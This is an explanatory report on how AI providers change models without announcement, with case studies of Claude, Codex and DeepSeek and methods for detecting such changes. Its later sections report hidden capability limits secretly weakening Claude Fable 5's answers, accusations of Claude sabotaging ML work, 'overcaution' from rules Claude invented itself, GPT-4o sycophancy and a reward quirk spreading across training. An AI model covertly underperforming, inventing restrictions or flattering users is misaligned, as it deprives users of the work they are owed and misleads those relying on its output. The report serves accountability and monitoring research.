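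The last bug was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. When Claude picks a token, the software first narrows the choice to the most probable candidates, and on Google's chips it used a fast approximate method to find them. New code deployed on August 26 exposed a fault in this method, which then sometimes returned completely wrong candidates. Anthropic confirmed the effect on a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic did not report what share of requests was affected by this bug or by the one that corrupted text.

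From late August, a Sonnet 4 user could run into any of the three problems. The symptoms differed between models and chips, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause and looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change to the servers.

Anthropic's own tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If one wrong token appears in a calculation, the model may correct itself a line later and still get the answer right, so its test score hardly changes. The tests were also noisy. Privacy rules slowed the search by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations, which contained the best evidence.

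Users therefore noticed the problem first. Their reports in early August were hard to tell apart from the usual complaints, but by late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. Anthropic rolled back the faulty setting on September 2 and corrected the routing on its own service on September 4.

Anthropic's first public notice understated the problem. According to the notice, as quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, the routing bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and the incident was resolved. The percentage was small over the whole month but not in the worst hour, and the repair was not finished everywhere. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates its completion to September 16 on Google's cloud service and September 18 on Amazon's. The full post-mortem on September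 17 was much more informative, and Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that real users reach.

Calling a fixed snapshot would not have protected a customer from these bugs, because a snapshot identifies only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights were fine, and the faults were in a setting, a compiler and the choice of server. The cerebral palsy fault in Arkansas arose in much the same way. A company can also cause this kind of change without knowing, and then it cannot announce the change until somebody complains.

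### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, the problem was further from the model, in the software around it. Claude Code users complained for about six weeks, and *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described a wave of anger over the tool's performance by mid-April. On April 23, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which again found three causes, all of which this time began as intended changes to the product.

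On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. A message inside the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. Users soon began complaining that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7, after 34 days.

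This change lasted longer than the other two, even though Anthropic had disclosed it. Anthropic knew exactly what it had changed, but spent much of that time making the setting easier to see because it assumed that people who wanted more effort would choose it.

The March 26 change was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model can refer back to why it edited a file. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but increasingly without the record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

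The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. It caused trouble only in sessions that had been left idle, which a short test is unlikely to include. Two unrelated experiments at Anthropic also made the bug hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10, fifteen days after the release. Anthropic's newer model, Opus 4.7, later found the bug when given the faulty code and enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

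Finally, on April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. The line limited text between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

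Anthropic's first round of tests found nothing in weeks, but its second, on the same model, found the fault in days because it used more tests and isolated each line of the prompt. Anthropic has promised to do this for every change to the Claude Code system prompt. It also promised to release risky changes gradually and to have more of its staff use the public version. Employees had been using a test version, so they were less likely to run into the problems customers were reporting.

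Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". That is true of the complaints as a whole, but not every user who thought Claude had become worse was necessarily affected, since the three changes affected different people at different times.

### Faults that took months to trace

OpenAI's investigation of Codex, its programming tool, in October 2025 had a less satisfying result. Users had complained since a new model launched in September, although the company's usual measures showed nothing wrong. A team spent a week on the problem. It moved all employees to the version that customers used, removed more than 60 optional settings from the software, and built a way to trace a complaint to the hardware that had handled the conversation.

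*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. A growing share of sessions also used compaction, in which the software summarizes a conversation nearing the model's length limit and continues from the summary. In tests, the model did worse the more often a session was compacted. A user whose sessions began to need more compaction would see the tool getting worse even if the model had not changed.

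The investigation missed at least one regression. John Zachary Fitch, an outside developer, found that a security change released on October 1 altered the settings that Codex passed to the other programs it ran. For some users, those programs fell back to slower ways of working with no error message. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* dates the public report of the cause to January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release, and the fix to the next day. He could trace the cause because the Codex program's code is public, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could have found the compiler bug this way.

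A training fault can persist across model releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins for no good reason. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers. Staff noticed the increase while checking the model's verbal habits but did not find it alarming. They looked for the cause only after the next big increase, which came with GPT-5.4.

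At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A reward signal meant to encourage playful language had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the mentions spread to the model's other answers, probably because some of the text containing them went back into later training.

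OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which picked up the same habit, and had to add instructions in Codex telling the model to avoid it. The talk of goblins was harmless, but a more damaging habit could spread from one setting to another in the same way, and a rollback would not help much if the earlier versions had it too.

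### Do companies make their models worse on purpose?

Users often suspect that a company is secretly weakening its model to save money. Anthropic denied this in 2025, writing that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The bugs it described are fairly consistent with that denial. Producing stray Thai characters saves no money, and the bug that cleared Claude's reasoning in 2026 used up customers' allowances faster because the software could no longer reuse stored text.

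Several of the failures still came from attempts to save time and computing power. The corrupted text came from an optimization, and the compiler bug was in a shortcut for choosing tokens. All three Claude Code changes were meant to make the product faster, cheaper or less wordy. When Anthropic chose medium effort, its own tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting. The company wrote in the same post-mortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models". That is true of the model's weights, but a user who got worse answers because of a deliberate setting would reasonably disagree.

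Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic did weaken some answers on purpose. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, included limits on requests about developing advanced AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage about these limits from the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety. The limits would make Claude less effective by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, and would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. It wanted to avoid helping others speed up AI development in violation of its terms.

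Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected within hours, mainly because they thought a tool should either do what they ask or tell them that it won't. Anthropic apologized the next day and said that such requests would visibly go to an older model instead. It explained that visible limits take longer to build because people can probe them for ways around them, while hidden limits could be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. Blocking fewer innocent requests is a real advantage, but a researcher who got a weakened answer might have built on it for weeks without knowing.

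Anthropic had technically disclosed the limits, and Arkansas had included its formula in a long packet that few participants would read, but neither notified people when the limits or the formula affected them. Anthropic's disclosure did let outsiders find the policy within a day.

The episode made later denials harder to believe. In November 2026, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning projects. According to *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026), Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus answered that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. Arbus said some cases looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made up during a long task. Arbus also said that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training.

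The evidence for sabotage is weak so far. One developer compared a model trained with Claude's help to one trained with a competitor's, which can't distinguish sabotage from ordinary mistakes. Others got Claude to confess under questioning, but a model may confess because the user is pressing it to. According to Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), a gap that had seemed to support the accusation shrank to a statistically insignificant 7 percent when Xinya Du corrected the experiment.

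Companies seldom say when they first recognized a fault, so the table compares the failures by the number of days from release to the first repair, the longest that detection could have taken.

| Failure | What changed | Days to first repair | How it came to light | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Training rewards | 3 | User feedback and internal signals | Little beforehand, detailed report within days |
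| Claude routing | Choice of server | 30 | User reports | Brief notice, then full report |
| Claude corrupted text | Server setting | 8 | User reports | Full report afterward |
| Claude compiler bug | Code for choosing tokens | 9 (Haiku 3.5), 17 (Opus 3) | User reports | Brief notice, then full report |
| Claude Code effort | Default setting | 34 | User complaints | Message in the program at the time |
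| Claude Code lost reasoning | Product code | 15 | User complaints | Full report afterward |
| Claude Code word limits | System prompt | 4 | Broader tests after complaints | Full report afterward |
| Codex slowdown | Security code | 100 | Outside developer | Public code and bug report |
| Goblins | Training reward | About 120 | Users and staff | Full report afterward |
| Fable 5 hidden limits | Deliberate restriction | About 2 | Readers of the system card | Policy in the system card, no notice to affected users |

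## What AI providers disclose about changes to their models

A post-mortem covers a fault that a company has found and decided to explain. For other updates, customers and researchers have to rely on release notes, version names and safety reports. In their Silent Updates Scorecard of August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall assessed these for nine providers that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosting services, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, which run models from several companies.

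### How the scorecard works

The scorecard has 29 questions for providers, in seven groups. Some are about version names, changelogs and how the provider retires old models. Others are about whether the provider's chatbot runs the same model as its API (the interface through which other software calls a model) and whether its safety evaluations match particular versions. The rest are about whether outsiders can repeat a test and monitor the model over time. Four more questions apply only to hosting services.

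One person scored the providers, using public documents and ordinary API access. For each score, the rater recorded the source, the date and the exact passage, which produced more than 270 records. Where every provider scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for a counterexample before accepting the result. A co-author then audited the evidence to check whether each passage justified its score and whether similar evidence had earned similar scores. But nobody rescored the providers from scratch, so it isn't known how often two raters would disagree.

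The providers' mean score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 23, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. XAI, Mistral and DeepSeek had 15 each, AI21 had 12 and Meta had 8. Meta's score was low partly because its API had a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the rater could see.

Cohere has a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, 62.9 to 62.2. Cohere and AI21 have no comparable consumer chatbot, so the two chatbot questions don't apply to them and their maximum score is 35 instead of 37. The 44.4 percent figure is the mean score divided by 37, despite these lower maximums. Averaging the nine percentages gives 45.0 percent.

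The totals should not carry much weight, because the points don't reflect how important each question is. Three questions about how long a provider supports its models and how much notice it gives before retiring them are worth up to three points each, or nine of the 37. The question of whether an outsider can connect the model in service to its safety evaluation is worth only one point. A company could move up the ranking by keeping old models longer, without making its updates any easier to see.

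Bommasani and colleagues measure openness much more broadly in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which also covers topics such as training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this does not necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the questions for the first time that year and raised the standard for a useful answer. They also added companies, including xAI, which tied for the lowest score, 14.

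XAI scored near the average on the Silent Updates Scorecard, so a company can reveal very little about how it builds its models and still label their versions about as well as its competitors do. Both projects found weak disclosure after release, but of different kinds. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists how people use the models and how the models affect society among the subjects on which the whole industry is opaque. A company could publish detailed usage figures without disclosing that it had changed a safety filter.

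### Why a list of launches misses most changes

Abraham and Bucknall divide changes into three layers. Changes to the model alter its weights, for instance through further training or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and computing power. The surrounding system includes the system prompt, safety filters, search sources, tools, routing and the limit on computing power for each answer. The surface is the product that people see. A chatbot and an API can behave differently under the same model name, and a product can switch models mid-conversation.

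A changelog that lists only launches has an entry for each newly named model, but it omits changes such as a rewritten system prompt or a tighter filter. None of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 involved a new model, and OpenAI did not rename GPT-4o when it retrained the model into its flattering version.

Documentation of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, has a similar gap. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Many of their developers focused on the underlying language model and disclosed little or nothing about the safety of the agent built on it.

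Eight of the nine providers on the scorecard keep a changelog or release notes, most of which cover new models and prices. Three or four providers describe changes in how an existing model behaves; Abraham and Bucknall report four in their text but three in the tally beside it. Only two flag changes relevant to safety, such as a model refusing more or fewer requests.

Customers sometimes have to fill in details that providers leave out. ARI's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* reports that Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published much better test results without explaining what had produced them. Anthropic kept the same name, so many developers started calling the new version Claude 3.6.

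### Ten models called deepseek-chat

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, let developers call its models through the alias deepseek-chat. Ten entries in its *Change Log* (2026) record a new model behind that name between May 17, 2024, and December 1, 2025. The alias moved from a version of DeepSeek-V2 through V2.5, V3 and V3.1 to V3.2, and two of the switches came a week apart in September 2025. Software that called deepseek-chat kept working without edits, but a different model answered after each switch.

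These updates were not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's stricter test, since DeepSeek gave each one a version and a date. The entries are still a poor guide to what might go wrong, because every before-and-after score in them is an improvement, such as a rise from 39.6 to 59.4 on a set of competition math problems in March 2025. Four entries contain no test results.

DeepSeek mentioned faults in V3.1 only when it announced a version that reduced them. Its changelog in August 2025 listed only the model's improvements. Users reported that answers mixed Chinese with English and sometimes contained abnormal characters. On September 22, after V3.1 had been in service for 32 days, the company wrote that its next version did this less.

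DeepSeek also emailed developers about V3.1. *Important Update* (2025), dated the day after the changelog entry, states that the API "has been fully upgraded", so anyone who relied on the email learned of the switch too late to test the new model first. None of the ten changelog entries gives a model name for calling the replaced version, so a developer who found a regression could not have learned from the changelog how to go back.

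In April 2026 DeepSeek switched deepseek-chat to another model, V4-Flash, and scheduled the old name's retirement for July. Customers could move to names with version numbers, such as deepseek-v4-flash, but the models behind those names changed too. At first deepseek-v4-flash called a preview, then a retrained official release from July 31, and V4.1 Flash from September 10. A version number in a name therefore does not guarantee that the name refers to a fixed snapshot.

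Changelogs can also be wrong. In its January 2025 changelog, DeepSeek introduced deepseek-reasoner as its new model R1, but in the next sentence told developers they could use that name to call V3.

Hosting services can also change which model a name refers to. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes how Together AI redirected requests for "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3" to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI had announced the switch publicly, but software that used the old name would have received the new model's answers without an error.

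A model can also behave differently on two services at the same time, even under the same name. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts that discloses how precisely it stores the weights of the models it runs. These differences hardly show in the total scores, because six hosts scored three points out of four and Fireworks AI scored two.

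### From the safety report to the model in service

Providers often publish long safety reports, which customers and regulators use to judge a model. The reports help only if they describe the model that people are using. Abraham and Bucknall, whose counts show where the link between report and model breaks, call that link a chain of custody, a term for the record that tracks a piece of evidence from where the police found it to the courtroom.

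| What the provider makes available | Providers |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to keep calling one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, partly |
| A way to confirm that the tested model is the one in service | 0 of 9 |

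OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers use dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't match those names to snapshots, so an auditor can't tell which snapshot the scores apply to.

Anthropic gets partial credit for naming a fixed version and stating that it evaluated the final release of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its results for dangerous capabilities are the highest among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate how dangerous a model could be, but the results may not apply to the version customers get.

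Even if the right snapshot were named, the customer would have to trust the provider, because the provider also supplies any version name returned with an API response. Chatbot customers get even less information, since none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is running.

These zeros mean that an honest provider and a dishonest one could publish the same documents, but they don't show that any company swapped a model after testing it.

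### How a content hash fixes a version

Replicate, one of the hosting services, identifies versions by a content hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one, which makes it harder to change a version unnoticed.

A sample version identifier in Docs.rs' *Module replicate_rust::version*, a guide for programmers, begins "5797a99e" and has 64 characters. Each character can take 16 values, so there are 16⁶⁴ possible identifiers, and the chance that two different versions would share one by accident is negligible.

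A researcher can write down the hash when testing a model and use it to call the same version months later, which an alias doesn't guarantee.

A hash can reveal changes only in what it covers. Replicate's *Model versions* explains that developers publish a new version when they retrain a model, fix a bug in its code or update other software it depends on. A hash of the weights alone would have stayed the same throughout Anthropic's three bugs in 2025, since the weights never changed. To reveal such faults, the hash would have to cover the code and settings used to run the model, which is harder for a company that runs one model on several kinds of chips.

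The customer sees an identifier and an answer, not the files on Replicate's computers, and still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies. Abraham and Bucknall therefore slightly overstate what the hash does when they write that it lets an evaluator verify that the served model is identical to the tested one.

According to Replicate's *Official models*, customers can call more than 100 popular models by name alone, without a hash, and the company keeps these models "up to date with the latest version". Replicate promises to keep the format of the inputs and outputs stable, so a customer's software should keep running, but the content of the answers can still change.

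### Contracts that restrict testing

If providers don't disclose a change, outsiders could look for it by testing the model repeatedly. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict such tests or could plausibly be read as restricting them.

Cohere's terms are the clearest. Its *Terms of Use* (2022) bars customers from using the service for "monitoring availability, performance or functionality" or for any other benchmarking, and lets the company change any part of the service without notice. Cohere (2025) repeats the ban on monitoring in its API agreement. A customer who ran the same questions every week to check for regressions would seem to break that rule. Cohere's *Usage Policy* allows limited research exceptions, but a researcher who has to ask for one needs permission from the company being tested. Cohere loses one point on the scorecard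 for the ban and still has the highest percentage.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI instead restrict customers from using their services to develop competing products. Abraham and Bucknall count this as a restriction on benchmarking because a company could use it against a tester. That reading is possible, but it treats a clause about competitors as equivalent to an outright ban on benchmarking, even though a university researcher who compares two versions of Claude isn't obviously building a competing product.

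Their main example is Anthropic's decision in summer 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI said it had been using Claude to measure progress and improve safety, which it called standard industry practice. However, TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* reports that Anthropic offered to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The dispute shows that a provider can use such a clause to shut out a tester, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic objects to testing itself.

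Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbor, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set time. The bar on commercial purposes could exclude some of those with the most reason to test, such as a company whose product depends on the model.

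### Why providers don't disclose every change

Companies often can't predict how a model's behavior will change. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, said that training models "can be more discovery than invention". He said the company had long wanted to describe the differences between models in its release notes but did not want to give "false confidence with a shallow story".

OpenAI misjudged a GPT-4o update that it expected to be subtle, which is a good reason for providers not to promise a complete description of a change's effects. But a provider that edits a system prompt knows what it edited and when. It can publish the date and the part it changed while admitting that it doesn't know all the effects, and customers can then decide whether to run their own tests.

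Another objection is that people would stop reading the notices. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss cases in which an expert user can't explain why a new version gives a different output from the old one on the same input. They argue that announcing every change would make the important ones easy to miss and disrupt people's work, since a doctor treating an emergency, for example, can't stop to read technical documentation. They propose setting thresholds for disclosure and giving different users different information.

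Their argument is strong against sending everyone every notice, but much weaker against keeping a complete public log. The log is useful even if the doctor doesn't read it, because when a hospital notices strange results, its technical staff can check whether anything changed that week.

Secrecy also benefits providers. Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist mandatory disclosure because it would raise costs, invite more audits and limit their freedom to adjust a product quickly. Some secrecy is also protective, since a detailed description of a new safety filter could help people get around it. A provider could still log a change to the filter without publishing how the filter works.

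### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers. One of these, the capability trigger, applies when an update moves a model's test results past a threshold, significantly changes what the model refuses to do, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The provider would then have to repeat the full safety evaluation.

A drift trigger would require the provider to update its documentation when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. A component trigger would require the provider to log, within a fixed period, any change to a part of the surrounding system, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing.

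The sycophantic version of GPT-4o might not have set off a capability trigger, because its general test results were good and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. A drift trigger would have been more likely to catch it, since its answers probably read differently even where its scores did not drop. But a drift trigger would also flag harmless changes in style, so someone would still have to judge whether a change was harmful.

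Component triggers would have covered two of the Claude Code changes, the lower reasoning effort and the word limits, without anyone first having to show that the product had become worse. They would not clearly have covered Anthropic's compiler bug, because the code that runs a model on a chip is not on the list of components. Anthropic didn't know about the bug at the time, but it knew it had deployed new code on August 26. Adding such deployments to the list would give investigators a date to compare with the first complaints.

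The thresholds are harder to get right. Abraham and Bucknall call theirs illustrative and leave open which behaviors should count and how much they may change. If a provider had to report any drop of more than two points on a test, four updates that each lowered the score by 1.5 points would lower it by six points without requiring a report, unless the provider compared each new version with the last one it had reported on. A threshold for the average could also miss serious harm to a small group, just as the total number of deaths did not reveal the harm to younger liver patients.

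Providers could also train their models to do well on the fixed tests while behavior changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, and accept that this would only reduce the problem. Scores on new questions can't be compared with scores on old ones, so the tester would have to run the old model on the new questions, which is possible only if the provider has kept the old snapshot available.

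## Detecting an unannounced model change from outside

A customer who suspects that a provider has changed a model can usually only send prompts and read the answers. This is a black-box test, one that uses a system's inputs and outputs without access to its workings. A single different answer is weak evidence of a change, since a model's output varies from run to run.

Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, answers can vary without a change of model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this setting in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with 100 questions on two models whose weights are public. The answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from copies on the researchers' own computers. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on which other requests they are handling, and a tiny difference can change which token the model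 picks when two are almost equally probable. The tester therefore has to find out whether the answers differ more than they would by chance.

### The basic test

The tester chooses some prompts, sends each one several times and saves the answers as a baseline. Later, the tester sends the same prompts with the same settings and collects a second set. A formula then measures the difference between the two sets as a single number, called the distance.

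To learn how large a distance chance alone would produce, the tester mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two piles and measures the distance between the piles. A computer repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the real distance between old and new answers should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one, so if 10 shuffles out of 1,000 reach it, the p-value is 1 percent. Testers commonly report a change when the p-value is below 5 percent, accepting a false alarm in one of every 20 tests of an unchanged model. A test's power is the share of real changes it detects.

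The tester needs a baseline from before the change. Someone who starts collecting answers after complaints begin has nothing to compare them with unless the provider still offers the old snapshot or the model's weights are public.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Public interest in this subject grew in the summer of 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse. In the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked OpenAI's March and June snapshots of the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 was right 97.6 percent of the time in March and 2.4 percent in June.

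All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the model on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version was really checking the numbers. The March version would list the possible divisors and then, without trying them, assert that none worked. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behavior had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost an ability.

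They had a similar objection to the coding test, which checked whether the model's output ran without edits. The June version added text around its code, so its output failed even when the code was correct.

Chen and colleagues revised the study and added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 percent to 51.1 percent, which is close to chance. The drop came from the primes, where accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, while accuracy on composites rose from 70.4 to 99.8 percent. The March version did better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, which had no prime factors below 30, probably because most ordinary composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

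The revised study also found that, when asked to think step by step, the June version gave answers averaging about four characters, down from 638. Without that instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6 to 51.0 percent, so much of the larger drop came from the June version ignoring the instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the change and agreed that it could break products built on the model. A developer's software can stop working even if a different prompt would still bring out the old ability.

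The study compared two snapshots that OpenAI had labeled as different, so it measured a known change rather than detecting a hidden one. Later researchers mostly claimed only that the answers as a whole had changed, which they could test without deciding which answers were correct.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers token by token. For two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions where both have the same token. This count is the kernel, a measure of similarity, written k below. If the model has changed, an old answer and a new one should be less alike than two old answers or two new ones. The distance is

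distance = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

Suppose two old answers match in 20 positions on average, two new answers also match in 20, and an old and a new answer match in only 15. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about 20 and the distance would be about zero.

In simulations, researchers asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of 10 answers per passage, or 250 from each of the two models being compared. At the 5 percent threshold, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized or watermarked models (watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a model's text), so it missed about one such change in four. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantization. It also detected further training on computer code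 more than half the time, although none of the prompts involved code.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and her co-authors then tested 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models on one of nine services, against the weights that Meta had published. Eleven endpoints differed from those weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider learned of the research before publication.

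Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. By this measure, its version of one Llama model was as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, Perplexity's version gave the same publisher and year, "St. Martin's Press, 1988", in all three answers printed in the paper, while the answers from Meta's version varied. Such repetition could come from a sampling setting rather than a cheaper model, and the test can't distinguish between the two. The test also compared services with a reference at one time, so it doesn't show when any of them changed.

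### Reading the token probabilities

Running a test like this every hour becomes expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made it much cheaper by using more of the information behind each word. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, usually as logarithms. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records these log probabilities. After several repetitions, the distance is

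S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

where each a is a token's average log probability in the old sample and each b is its average in the new one. Shuffling then gives a p-value as before. One letter can be enough because retraining or quantizing a model usually alters nearly all its weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities even for a prompt unrelated to the change.

The method could detect a single step of further training. It was less reliable with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on to the model and makes much smaller changes.

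However, the researchers found that only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that Anthropic did not offer them in March 2025, so this test probably could not have detected that summer's faults in Claude.

For such services, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that leave the model almost exactly undecided between two tokens. At temperature zero, tiny rounding differences decide which token the model outputs, so the answer keeps switching. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the answer stops switching. The tester finds these "border inputs" by sending random one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers.

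The test uses five border inputs and collects three new answers to each. If the two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times with probability 1/4. The probability that this happens on all five inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000, so a few very short answers can be strong evidence of a change.

The table compares the cost of running each test hourly for a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The last column is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher distance than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The figure for border inputs comes from a larger set of models than the other figures do.

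| Test | What it reads | Yearly cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Multiple-choice answers | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token answers | $146 | 0.67 |
| Border inputs | First token | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the first token | $0.14 | 0.92 |

### What monitoring has found

Chauvin and colleagues used token probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from the providers, outsiders can't know how many of the 37 suspected changes were real.

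The border-input test is somewhat better confirmed. In 23 days it found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints, and the date of one matched Together AI's announced switch from an old Mistral model to a newer one. The test found this real change without using the announcement, though a single match doesn't establish an error rate.

### How a change can escape these tests

A test that checks only the first token can miss a change later in the answer. For example, the word limits Anthropic added to Claude Code in 2026 might have left the first word of many answers unchanged. Border inputs also work only if the tester can see the first token the model writes. The researchers found usable border inputs on 78 percent of 131 endpoints, and the method failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning.

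Quantization is also hard to detect from text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of quantized models from that of the originals, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. A standard knowledge test did not help much either, since one large Llama model scored 78.17 percent before quantization and 77.84 percent after.

A provider could also send only some requests to a different model. Cai and colleagues found that model equality testing did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a quantized model. Requests can also go to the wrong model by accident. Anthropic's routing bug initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so a sample of 250 answers would have contained about two affected ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test meant to estimate the share of requests that go to another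 model.

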